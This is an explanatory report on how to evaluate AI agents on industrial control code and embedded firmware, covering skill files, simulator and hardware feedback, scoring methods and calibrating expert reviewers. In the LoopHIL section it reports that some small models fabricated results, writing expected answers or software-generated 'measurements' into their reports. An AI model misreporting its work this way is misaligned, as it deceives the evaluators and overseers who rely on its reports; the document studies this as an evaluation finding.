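Koziolek and colleagues estimate that Spec2Control saves 94% to 96% of the labour of drawing a diagram. They leave out the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does what the narrative requires, because this check is necessary either way. Counting that time for both manual and automated drawing would still lower the percentage saved.

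They put the median checking time at 42.8 minutes per section. They assume that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, or 85.6 to 128.4 minutes. With Spec2Control an engineer spends about 5 minutes fixing obvious errors. Without the check, the saving is

1 − 5 / 85.6 = 94% to 1 − 5 / 128.4 = 96%.

With the check included on both sides, the work takes 47.8 minutes with Spec2Control and 128.4 to 171.2 minutes without it. The saving becomes

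1 − 47.8 / 128.4 = 63% to 1 − 47.8 / 171.2 = 72%.

A saving of two-thirds would still be very valuable, but it is an estimate, because nobody timed engineers doing the work with and without Spec2Control. The checking times come from a formula that allows, for example, one minute per connection, and the drawing times are multiples of those. The formula assumes that checking a model's diagram takes no longer than checking a colleague's. But an engineer who draws a diagram has read the narrative closely and can explain each choice to the reviewer, and nobody has done that reading when Spec2Control draws it. If checking took twice as long for the model's diagrams, the saving would fall to between 29% and 47%.

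### Developers' own research problems

AI developers can test models on their own proprietary work without showing it to anyone else. OpenAI does this with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, described in its GPT-5 system card (2025). The test has 20 problems from its own research and engineering, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. They include unexplained drops in performance and subtle bugs in training code. The model gets the relevant code and records from the time and has to work out what went wrong. GPT-5 solved hardly any of them, though several generations of models have since replaced it.

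The ground truth is unusually good because OpenAI's staff had already found the cause of each problem, and not finding it sooner had hurt their work. An infusion pump maker could build the same kind of test from its own fault reports, starting with any driver that passed its tests and then corrupted data under load. However, outsiders can't check the problems or the marking. With only 20 problems, a score of 50% would also have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. And a developer that trains new models on its internal code and discussions could contaminate its own test, even though nothing in the test was ever public.

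*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a different part of research, choosing which experiments to run. A model designs the experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

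TasteVal probably depends much less on private material than OpenAI-Proof Q&A does. The recruited experts had to attempt the tasks using what they already knew and what the study gave them, so the tasks can't have relied heavily on one laboratory's unpublished records. The tasks do require judgment about what to try next, which researchers learn mostly by practice and seldom write down. The result is evidence that a model can match experts at a partly tacit skill, at least where it can run many experiments on a computer and see the results. Whether a model knows what a particular company has kept private, such as the rules for combining blocks that ABB's researchers had to get from its engineers, remains untested.

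## Controlled experiments on expert knowledge, feedback and real hardware

ABB's researchers interviewed control engineers before using Spec2Control with the company's own libraries, but they didn't report results without the engineers' advice, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A researcher could measure it by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the advice. The same method works for feedback, such as compiler errors or readings from a circuit board. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly on firmware.

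### Skill files for three boards

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, tested skill files, short documents of domain guidance that a model receives with its task. A model has to solve each of the 42 tasks in their benchmark, IoT-SkillsBench, on three platforms: an Arduino board, an ESP32-S3 chip with its maker's framework ESP-IDF, and an nRF52840 chip with the Zephyr operating system. The 12 easiest tasks include blinking an LED in Morse code. Another 16 involve a standard protocol for communicating with a sensor or display. The 14 hardest combine several parts, as in a safe that unlocks when someone types 1234 on a keypad.

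Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, wrote the firmware in a single pass. It saw no compiler errors and couldn't run anything. A person then compiled each program, loaded it onto the real board and watched what it did, which took about 100 hours in all. The model worked with no skill files, with files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from its own knowledge, or with files by engineers who knew the boards. The number of tasks it solved on the first attempt, out of 42, was:

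| Skill files | Arduino | ESP-IDF | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| Written by a model | 39 | 26 | 19 |
| Written by experts | 41 | 40 | 39 |

The expert files raised the number of successes from 87 to 120 out of 126. Nearly all of the gain came on ESP-IDF and Zephyr, where 26 of the 34 original failures were programs that compiled but did not work correctly on the board. The model-written files made no clear difference overall, with 84 successes.

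Some of the failures were due to chance. With five attempts at each task and no files, the model solved 101 of the 126, so it didn't need the files to solve at least 14 of the tasks it had failed the first time.

The expert files contain advice that a colleague might give a newcomer. The advice in one of the Zephyr files is to record in the board's configuration whether a pin is "on" at high or low voltage, and to write only "on" and "off" in the code. This is public knowledge that the model had failed to apply. The experiment therefore shows that expert advice can help, but it doesn't measure the value of anything a company keeps secret.

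### What the experts saw first

The main flaw in the experiment is that the experts wrote their files after seeing the model's failures on the same 42 tasks that Li, Cheng and colleagues then used to measure how much the files helped. For each task, the experts received the code the model had produced without any files, the compiler errors and a record of what the board did. One file recommends a particular header to prevent a compiler error in recent versions of ESP-IDF. This advice looks like a correction of something in those logs.

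The score of 120 therefore partly reflects how well experts can correct mistakes they already know about. The comparison with the model-written files is also unfair, because the model that wrote them had read the tasks but had not seen any failures. Its files were much longer too, which may have made them harder to use.

Gains of this kind often shrink on new tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, studied skill files that a model revises after failing practice tasks, such as spreadsheet edits and bug repairs. Of the 21 files that helped on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. One file included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. After the model changed this to creating one every time, success rose by 5 points on the practice tasks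 and fell by 5 on the new ones. An experienced engineer is probably less likely to make that mistake, and the ESP-IDF header would be useful in many other programs, so some of the gain in IoT-SkillsBench would very likely carry over, but nobody has measured how much.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *SkillsBench*. Their contributors drew skill files from public repositories or earlier experience, and automated checks rejected files that contained expected outputs, specific file names or other clues to a task's answer. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the files raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 14 tasks about industrial and physical systems, the rate rose from 23.9% to 39.6%. These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because reviewers removed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference.

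Agents in SkillsBench scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own files before starting work than when they had no files. But models can produce better files than these. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on the same benchmark with files that a model had optimised automatically, compared with 56.4% with human-written files.

A clean replication of IoT-SkillsBench would set some tasks aside before anyone ran the model, and freeze the skill files before testing. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a similar protocol. The replication should hold out components as well as tasks, because if the experts had watched the model misread a motion sensor, a different task with the same sensor wouldn't really be new. It could choose, say, seven of the benchmark's 23 components and hold out every task that uses any of them.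 The experts would see none of the model's code, errors or results for those tasks.

An auditor could then check the files for leaked answers. *SkillRevise* (2026) has a checklist that prohibits final answers, exact patches, hidden tests and expected outputs, but allows rules that would also work on related tasks with different values. Finally, a model should write its own set of files from the same failure records the experts saw. If its files worked as well as theirs, the benefit would have come from seeing the failures, not from expertise.

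### When agents can test their own firmware

The model in IoT-SkillsBench had to write firmware without trying it, which no engineer would do. Several of the same researchers, at Duke University, later built a simulator that lets an agent test its work. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, adapted 117 task descriptions to six combinations of board and framework, which gave 598 tasks. Eight models attempted every task with three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 runs:

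| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| See compiler errors | 79.9% |
| Also run the program and read the text it printed | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the outputs | 89.1% |

Printed text helped little because a faulty program can print something plausible. One task uses a sensor that can measure either ultraviolet or ordinary light. An agent set the wrong bit, so the sensor never entered its ultraviolet mode and the program kept printing zero, which is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors. When the agent could change the inputs, it set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500, saw that the reading was still zero and found the mistake.

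Extra effort doesn't explain the improvement, because agents that received only compiler errors as feedback levelled off near 80% even when they spent ten times the cost of a first working build.

GPT-6.1 Sol passed 90% of the Zephyr tasks in EmbedGym with compiler errors as its only feedback and no expert files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 57% of the Zephyr tasks in IoT-SkillsBench. The gap suggests that newer agents need much less of what the experts supplied, although the two sets of tasks differ and GPT-6.1 Sol could also search files and fix compiler errors. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote EmbedGym's tasks and reference firmware, which may have helped it.

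Zhao and colleagues also loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the simulator. The other program read a compass chip incorrectly. The simulator followed the chip's datasheet and froze the reading, but the real board had a cheaper clone that tolerated the error. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate on these tasks, but emulators of this kind generally don't model a data cache, so they wouldn't reproduce the sensor driver's cache fault.

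Many of the remaining failures didn't come from a lack of information. In 43% of 501 failed runs where the agent had full control of the simulator, it overlooked a bug visible in its own test output. In another 35%, it tested normal inputs but not the case that failed.

### Feedback from someone else's tests

An agent that misreads a requirement will probably write tests with the same mistake. García-Carrasco and colleagues examined this with their five control tasks on a simulated ESP32 chip. Seven models tried each task three times under each of four conditions, for 420 runs in total. In the most restricted condition, the agent had one submission and no tools for testing. In the main condition, it could test its own work but still submitted only once. The other two conditions allowed repeated submissions. In one, the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed the hidden tests, and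 in the other it received a detailed account of what went wrong.

| Model | No testing | Own tests | Pass or fail | Detailed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (of 15) | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (of 15) | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (of 15) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (of 15) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Three smaller Qwen models (of 45) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| All seven (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

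Giving the agents a way to test their own work made almost no difference, while giving them detailed results from the hidden tests added 17 passes. An agent may check that a pump starts at a low level and stops at a high one, but never check that it keeps its previous state in between. The hidden tests cover this case, so reporting the failure points the agent to the requirement it missed.

Part of the gain must come from repeated submissions, since a model that can try again has more chances to pass. The samples are also small. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, for most baseline scores, their experiment could reliably detect a change in a single model's pass rate only if it was at least 44 to 49 points. The combined results for all seven models are more informative, but the experiment could still have missed a benefit from self-testing as large as the one in EmbedGym.

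Detailed feedback also requires good tests. A company with thorough tests for its pump firmware can give an agent this feedback, but an outside evaluator usually can't, because the requirements a newcomer would miss are often the ones the company hasn't published.

### Real radios and unsupported claims

*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real radio equipment. In the hardest task, the agent has to write firmware for a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and get an ordinary commercial receiver to accept 500 packets. Firmware with a timer that is half a percent off will compile and run without an error, but the receiver will reject the packets.

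Six models each attempted four tasks twice, once in their makers' usual coding tools and once through LoopHIL. They completed 13 of 24 runs (54%) in the usual tools and 19 of 24 (79%) with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, one of the six models succeeded in the usual tools and five succeeded with LoopHIL.

Shah and colleagues credit the improvement to putting hardware in the loop, but the baseline agents had the same hardware attached and could control it with ordinary commands. LoopHIL added ready-made tools for the equipment, measurements in a form that a model can use, checks that identify the faulty device, and expert notes. The experiment can't separate their effects, but it does suggest that access to equipment isn't enough if an agent has to work out how to operate it. In a follow-up that added a logic analyser, which records signals on a pin, all the LoopHIL agents used it, but only two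 of the six baseline agents captured anything.

The result for the whole set is fairly convincing despite the single runs. Six failures became successes and no success became a failure. If LoopHIL made no difference, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

Some agents reported results that they hadn't obtained. In seven baseline runs and four LoopHIL runs, the reported numbers met every target but an independent check of the hardware data didn't support them. All 11 cases came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote the expected answer directly into the results, gave values that no measurement could produce or generated the "measurements" in software. An evaluator who accepted the reported numbers would have given the baseline agents 20 passes instead of 13.

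A lenient check can also mislead an agent that reports its results correctly. When the researchers added the goal of reducing the tag's power use, the number of LoopHIL agents that completed the hardest task fell from five to one. This was partly because the extra work used up time and partly because LoopHIL's own decoder tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did. An agent could therefore make a change that saved power and passed the check but left the receiver unable to read the packets.

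### Three scores for the same plant code

Tu and colleagues built 65 plant tasks from Spec2Control's narratives to test whether a model's code works inside an existing control project. The model receives the description of one section, the available function blocks and a project with the relevant logic missing. The researchers compared their own agent, SemaPLC, with AutoPLC, Agents4PLC and LLM4PLC. LLM4PLC is an older system that also repairs code using a compiler and a model checker.

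Each program gets three scores:

- *Compilation* records whether the whole project builds with the new code in it.
- *The text score* is the percentage of requirements that the program's text satisfies, such as calling a certain block or containing a certain number. There are 502 of these requirements, with a median of seven per task. Nothing runs.
- *The runtime score* compares the program's behaviour with that of a hidden reference program. Both run in up to six scenarios, including normal operation, readings beyond their limits and reversed on/off inputs. The score is the average share of output signals that match the reference exactly. A program that doesn't build or run gets zero.

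With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the four systems scored as follows:

| System | Compilation | Text | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 100.0 | 86.3 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 98.5 | 88.8 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 98.5 | 88.6 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC | 100.0 | 84.1 | 65.4 |

SemaPLC has the lowest text score and the highest runtime score. LLM4PLC's programs always compile but do worst when run. Tu and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, so some of these gaps are too small to settle the ranking. The gap between AutoPLC and SemaPLC is larger with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AutoPLC compiled on 95.4% of tasks and SemaPLC on 89.2%, but AutoPLC's runtime score was 45.7 and SemaPLC's was 57.4. A buyer choosing by compilation rate would therefore pick AutoPLC, even though its programs behaved less like the reference.

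### What each check added to SemaPLC

Tu and colleagues also ran SemaPLC without its checks and then added them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent first reviewed its program against the written requirements, then compiled it, and finally ran it with inputs it chose.

| Checks | Compilation | Text | Runtime | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 71.5 | 23.1 | 34,000 |
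| Review | 70.8 | 74.0 | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compilation | 83.1 | 77.8 | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compilation and running | 84.6 | 78.0 | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Running the program raised the runtime score by 10.4 points but barely changed the other two. For example, in a refinery task, a low flow should set a controller's output to 500, while a faulty sensor should set it to 2,500. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent simulated a low flow, detected the wrong value and corrected the program.

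Much of the overall gain came from getting code to run. Without any checks, about 75% of the outputs couldn't be compared with the reference because the program didn't run or the output was missing. With all the checks, that share fell to 21.5%, while correct outputs rose by 31 percentage points and wrong ones by 22. The checks therefore exposed many logic errors that had been hidden, and the agent didn't fix them all.

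The experiment tested only one model and one order of checks, so a check might add more or less in another position. The full version also used almost four times as many tokens as the version without checks, and Tu and colleagues didn't test the agent without checks on the same token budget. The EmbedGym results make it less likely that extra effort alone would have produced the gain.

### Why 98.6% and 65.4 can both be right

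Spec2Control made 98.6% of the required control-strategy connections on these 65 plant sections, while the best runtime score is 65.4. This gap doesn't show that one system is much better than the other or that either number is wrong.

Koziolek and colleagues report 98.6%, or 204 of 207 connections, across diagrams with 3 to 68 connections each. This figure excludes the timers and interlocks, which also affect the runtime score. The models and programming languages also differ, since Spec2Control used GPT-5 to draw diagrams and SemaPLC used GPT-5.5 to write Structured Text.

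Small error rates also add up. Suppose a diagram has 30 connections and each has a 98.6% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole diagram is right is then

0.986³⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The similarity to 65.4 is a coincidence, because the runtime score counts matching outputs rather than perfect programs. But the calculation shows that many diagrams can be faulty even when the connections are very good.

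Exact matching can also reject programs that an engineer would accept. For example, a plant description might require a pump to stop at a high level without specifying how it should restart. The reference program might restart it automatically, while the model's program waits for an operator to press a button. Both satisfy the description, and many engineers would prefer the second, but the outputs differ as soon as the level falls. A program that switches a valve one scan cycle later than the reference might also fail.

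If exact matching rejected one acceptable output in five and never passed a bad one, a score of 65.4 would correspond to about 82% acceptable outputs. Nobody has measured how often exact matching rejects acceptable outputs. But the score could also be too high, because it leaves out alarm and fault signals, which matter a great deal for safety.

### Missing context, feedback and ability

One way to estimate what a low score owes to missing help is to provide the help and see what share of the failures disappears:

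| Experiment | Help provided | Success without and with it | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-SkillsBench | Expert files written after seeing the failures | 69% to 95% | 85% |
| SkillsBench | Expert files written independently | 34% to 51% | 25% |
| EmbedGym | Control of simulated inputs and outputs | 80% to 89% | 46% |
| SemaPLC | Review, compilation and running | 23 to 54 | 40% |
| LoopHIL | Tools, checks and expert notes | 54% to 79% | 55% |

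The 85% figure is an upper estimate because of what the experts had seen. The 25% figure comes from much longer tasks, most of which would take a human specialist over an hour. The EmbedGym and SemaPLC results suggest that better feedback can remove a little under half of the failures in very different kinds of work.

The shares can't be added because context and feedback can replace each other. For example, Alefal found the 32-bit DMA rule by experimenting on a board, but a colleague's note could also have supplied it. None of the five experiments varied context and feedback separately. A better design would give some agents expert files, some a board, some both and some neither. If the files helped much less once the agents had a board, much of the apparent lack of knowledge would have been due to the agents having no way to test their work.

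Failures that remain when agents have good information and feedback are better evidence of missing ability. With full control of the simulator in EmbedGym, GPT-6.1 Sol failed fewer than 2% of the tasks, while the weakest model failed about a quarter. All the models had the same documents and tools, so most of that difference is probably due to ability. For the best current models, a low score on small firmware tasks with public frameworks is therefore more likely to reflect missing context or feedback than missing ability. The same conclusion doesn't follow for the plant projects, because nobody knows how many of the mismatched outputs an engineer would accept.

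Such large gains from feedback seem less likely when the missing knowledge is private. EmbedGym's simulator relies on public datasheets and driver code, so it can reveal mistakes that can be detected from those sources. A simulator built the same way for a company's pump would omit any unpublished quirk of the hardware, and an agent could test its firmware in that simulator for hours without discovering the quirk.

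## Getting reliable judgments from working experts

Only engineers can say how many of the mismatched outputs in SemaPLC's plant tests they would have accepted. An oracle's error rates also depend on expert verdicts. But qualified people are hard to recruit, can't always explain their decisions, and often disagree, so evaluators have to test the experts as well as the models.

### Who counts as an expert

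Experts are usually chosen for their years of experience. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, required at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and complete some training. The experts averaged 14 years of experience. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks in *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs PLC programs against a simulated plant. Each had at least five years' experience, and between them they covered PLC programming, system integration, commissioning and equipment control.

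Years of experience alone are a weak criterion for choosing experts in a closed domain. An engineer can write firmware for 15 years and never use a chip with a data cache. A more informative criterion is what a person has shipped, such as a driver that ran under load on a cached processor, or a pump that a regulator approved. Someone who has had to fix such a product in the field has probably learned things that aren't in any manual.

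Evaluators can also ask engineers to nominate the best people in their trade, which is a good way to find candidates but a poor way to rank them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 life scientists to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions in their fields. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings poorly predicted actual performance. Reviewing code is a different skill from estimating facts, so the result may not carry over fully, but it is still a reason to choose a broad group and test its members.

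### Why qualified engineers are hard to recruit

An engineer's confidentiality agreement may bar them from explaining a verdict, even when the program under review is synthetic. Former employees don't need an employer's consent, but their confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job. GDPval's experts include former employees of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, but the benchmark leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software, which rules out much of the work in a closed domain.

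A narrower request is easier for an employer to approve. The engineer could review only synthetic programs, give reasons only where a public source supports them, and otherwise record a verdict without an explanation. Evaluators would learn less from each review, but more engineers could take part.

Expert evaluation is also slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. In GDPval, an expert took more than an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. Each model produced three answers to each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's full-time work for one person.

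Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because most people who know a vendor's controllers well work for the vendor or its customers. Kim and colleagues withheld their reviewers' names and employers, which protects the reviewers but prevents outsiders from checking whether any had a stake in the result. An independent body could hold the names and publish only a statement of interests.

### Drawing out what experts don't say

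Experts tend to leave out steps that have become automatic, even when teaching. Medical researchers tested this by filming experts teaching an emergency airway procedure, then comparing the lessons with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews.

Such interviews belong to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert talks while doing the task. A firmware engineer might say "this buffer is cacheable, so I need to align it", and the interviewer learns what prompted the step. But people tend not to mention what they do without thinking, and talking can disturb the work. In a cued-recall interview, the interviewer asks about particular moments after the task, for example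 using a recording to prompt the expert's memory.

The critical decision method starts from a difficult incident that the expert handled. The interviewer first gets the story, then builds a timeline and goes back over each decision, asking what the expert noticed, what else it could have meant, and what a newcomer would have done. For the faulty sensor driver, these questions might reveal that the engineer suspected the cache because the fault disappeared in the debug build. The method suits rare faults, which nobody could expect to observe during a day's visit. Its drawback in a closed domain is that a detailed account can identify the customer.

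The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two associations of surgeons, describes interviews with typically more than 15 experts over about three to six months. The interviewers go through an operation step by step and ask about missing information, errors, examples of good and bad performance, and which step matters most to the patient. An evaluator could ask the same questions about commissioning a pump.

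Experts can also review flawed outputs. An engineer asked to list everything a good motor program needs will forget things, but may spot a dangerous program in seconds. For example, the reviewer who objected to the button-based interlock in AutoPLC's code might never have thought to write "don't infer the relay's state from the button" in a specification.

The faults that experts are shown may determine what they think about. If every program has a timing error, the reviewers will write rules about timing. The engineers who wrote skill files for IoT-SkillsBench similarly had the advantage of having already seen the model's failures. Evaluators should therefore include sound programs and code from several models and people, and hold back some outputs to test the resulting rules.

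### From an interview to a scoring rule

Suppose an interviewer shows a control engineer a program that starts a pump whenever a tank runs low. The program meets the written brief, but the engineer rejects it because the motor could restart every minute. When the interviewer asks what harm that would do, the engineer explains that each start heats the motor's windings, so the manufacturer limits the number of starts per hour. The interviewer then asks about exceptions, and the engineer mentions fire pumps, which have to run even at the risk of damaging the motor. The engineer adds that a timer is the normal solution but any reliable method would do.

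If the motor's data sheet allows six evenly spaced starts an hour, the evaluator can now write a rule that fails a program when two starts in a simulated run are less than ten minutes apart, unless the task concerns a fire pump. The rule doesn't require a timer, because the engineer didn't insist on one. The evaluator supplies the data sheet with the task but doesn't point out the limit, so the test shows whether the model checks for the limit without being prompted.

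*PLCWorld* describes how an engineer's objection became a rule. One task restricted what a program could do before it accepted a request. A reviewer noticed that the wording didn't clearly prohibit switching on a motor-driven axis whose target was its current position, since nothing would move. Kim and colleagues changed the task so that no axis may be switched on before the request is accepted. Another comment led them to loosen a rule that seemed to require the axes to return in a fixed order. The revision allows them to move at the same time if the protected space stays clear.

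Kim and colleagues revised 18 of their 100 tasks after the review. The reviewers had also rated the tasks in groups, and all 24 of their ratings for the clarity of completion and safety requirements were "Appropriate". Yet their comments on individual tasks led Kim and colleagues to clarify the completion conditions in three tasks, so asking about particular cases revealed problems that the group ratings had missed.

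A new rule also needs testing on programs with known verdicts. Kim and colleagues ran 72 alternative programs that solved tasks in valid but different ways, and their evaluator passed them all. They also wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and each one triggered the rule meant to catch it. These tests are useful, but they cover only faults the evaluator's makers had thought of. The four practitioners could have suggested others, but they saw only the task descriptions, not the reference programs or scoring rules.

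### Measuring agreement between two experts

In blind double rating, two experts judge the same output separately, without knowing each other's verdict or which model or person produced it. Complete blinding is hard. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Evaluators can standardise code formatting and remove comments, but then the experts can't judge whether the comments would help a colleague maintain the code.

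Suppose two experts each review 100 outputs:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 60 | 10 |
| First expert rejects | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 outputs, or 80%. But each accepts 70% of the outputs, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. Both would accept 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the outputs by chance and reject 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, which makes 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

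κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

With only 100 outputs, the 95% range for kappa is roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. If both experts accepted 78 outputs, both rejected 2, and each rejected 10 that the other accepted, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would fall to about 0.05. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts. For a safety claim, the rejections matter most. In the first example, at least one expert rejected 40 outputs, but both rejected only 20.

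The 20 split verdicts also affect the model's score. Its pass rate is 60% if an output needs both experts' approval and 80% if one approval is enough. In adjudication, a third expert settles the split cases, preferably after reading both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them. The original two can instead discuss each case until they agree, but the more senior one may win most of the arguments. In either case, the evaluators should keep the first verdicts, because the final ones don't show how much the experts disagreed.

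High agreement doesn't show that the experts are right, since they may share the same gap in their knowledge.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Analysts have used it in fields including volcanology, public health and aeronautics. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

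The analysts mix two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones they need expert judgment to answer. Calibration questions have answers that the analysts already know or will find out during the study, but that the experts don't know. These should come from the experts' own field, because doing well on general knowledge doesn't predict doing well on the target questions. For firmware, an evaluator might ask how many transfers in a million a certain driver will corrupt under load, and then measure the number on the board.

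Each expert gives three figures for each question. The middle figure is a best estimate, with the true value equally likely to be above or below it. The other two mark a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's range should miss the true value about once. For such an expert, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The method uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score, so a low score means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly by chance.

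An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. It multiplies this score by the accuracy score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, nine specialists estimated how much invasive species had cost the Great Lakes region. Their accuracy scores on 13 calibration questions ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and the method gave weight to only two of them. Those two specialists' combined judgment scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. Both combinations gave similar middle estimates of the costs, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

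Such results are common. Across 33 studies, 87 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05 and 233 did not. Those 233 may still have known their subjects well, since a good engineer can be bad at stating uncertainty. Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them overstates how well they work. But when analysts set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

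Cooke's method applies to numerical estimates, so it can't directly score a decision to accept or reject code. The evaluator can instead use a simpler version, which includes some programs with known faults and some known to be sound, and count how many of each an expert judges correctly. These counts estimate the expert's own sensitivity and specificity. The faulty sensor driver would be a good test item because running it under load on the production board shows whether it is faulty. A few items aren't enough, because an engineer who catches nine faults out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. This kind of test also can't score judgments of taste, such as how to name variables, because they have no correct answer.

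### How three projects used expert ratings

In the 2024 project that produced LLM4PLC, the older PLC system, a panel with PLC experience rated programs from 1 to 10. Programs that GPT-4 wrote by itself averaged 2.25 for correctness, and those it wrote within LLM4PLC averaged 7.75. The average for following industry standards rose from 2.75 to 6.0. A strength of the study is that the raters didn't know which model had written which program, though they did know the study's purpose.

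One of the averages is 6.125. If the raters gave whole numbers, the number of ratings must be a multiple of eight, and there may have been only eight. Averages also hide disagreement, since eight 6s and an even mix of 2s and 10s both average 6. LLM4PLC describes the rise in scores for industry standards as surprising, because its system didn't take those standards into account. Perhaps working code also tends to be tidier, or raters who liked a program scored it higher on everything. A correctness score of 7.75 also doesn't show how many of the programs an engineer would allow on a machine.

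*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming in Microcontroller-Driven IoT Applications* (2026) used two reviewers, one with 25 years' experience and one with 15. They scored code from 27 models for eight ESP32 projects, such as sending a sensor's readings to an online database. They scored the code separately, then agreed on final scores. The article doesn't report how often their initial scores matched or whether they knew which model had written the code. It acknowledges that their ratings of creativity and instructions could be subjective.

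The weights are also a problem. Functional quality counted for 54% of the score, but it covered complete code, suitable libraries and successful compilation, most of which a computer can check. Five models wrote a web server that stays responsive when several people connect at once. An engineer would probably call this better design, but the reviewers rewarded it under "creativity", which counted for less than 6%.

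Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *SemiKong*, used expert opinion to guide a model judge. SemiKong is a language model for semiconductor manufacturing, especially etching. Experts scored answers to questions from the field and explained their scores, and machine learning researchers turned the explanations into six criteria:

- clarity and directness
- practicality
- brevity
- logical flow
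- a tone suited to one engineer advising another
- useful examples

None of these six criteria measures correctness, so a clear, brief and practical answer with the wrong gas pressure could score well on all of them. The experts had also written correct answers, which could have been used to make a better criterion. Nguyen and colleagues expected the judge's scores to correlate closely with expert opinion, but the main text of their paper doesn't include a correlation or the number of experts who took part.

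The judge's scores may also be unstable. The larger SemiKong model scored 24.02 in total when compared with open models and 22.65 when compared with commercial ones. The 1.37-point difference is almost three times SemiKong's lead over Claude 3 Haiku, the best commercial model in the comparison. Different questions or settings could explain the difference, but then readers can't compare totals between the two tests.

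### When firms have different rules

Two competent engineers may disagree without either being wrong, because their employers have different rules. One firm may ban dynamic memory allocation altogether, while another allows it during start-up. To find out how much disagreement comes from such rules, evaluators can recruit at least two experts from each firm and calculate kappa separately for pairs from the same firm and pairs from different firms. If agreement is much higher within firms than between them, company rules are a likely cause of the disagreement.

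The simplest solution is to score models against one firm's standards. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares, 2026) describes a plan to do this with a validator that checks code against a company's standards, together with simulated equipment and feedback from the company's engineers. The result is directly useful to that company, but another firm can't assume that a model would score the same against its standards. A model that was never shown the standards can also only guess them.

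Evaluators can also score each output against several firms' rules. Suppose the two experts in the kappa example come from different firms and apply their own firm's rules without error. The model then scores 70% at each firm, but only 60% of its outputs are acceptable at both. Scoring this way is more informative than taking an average, though it requires experts from every firm.

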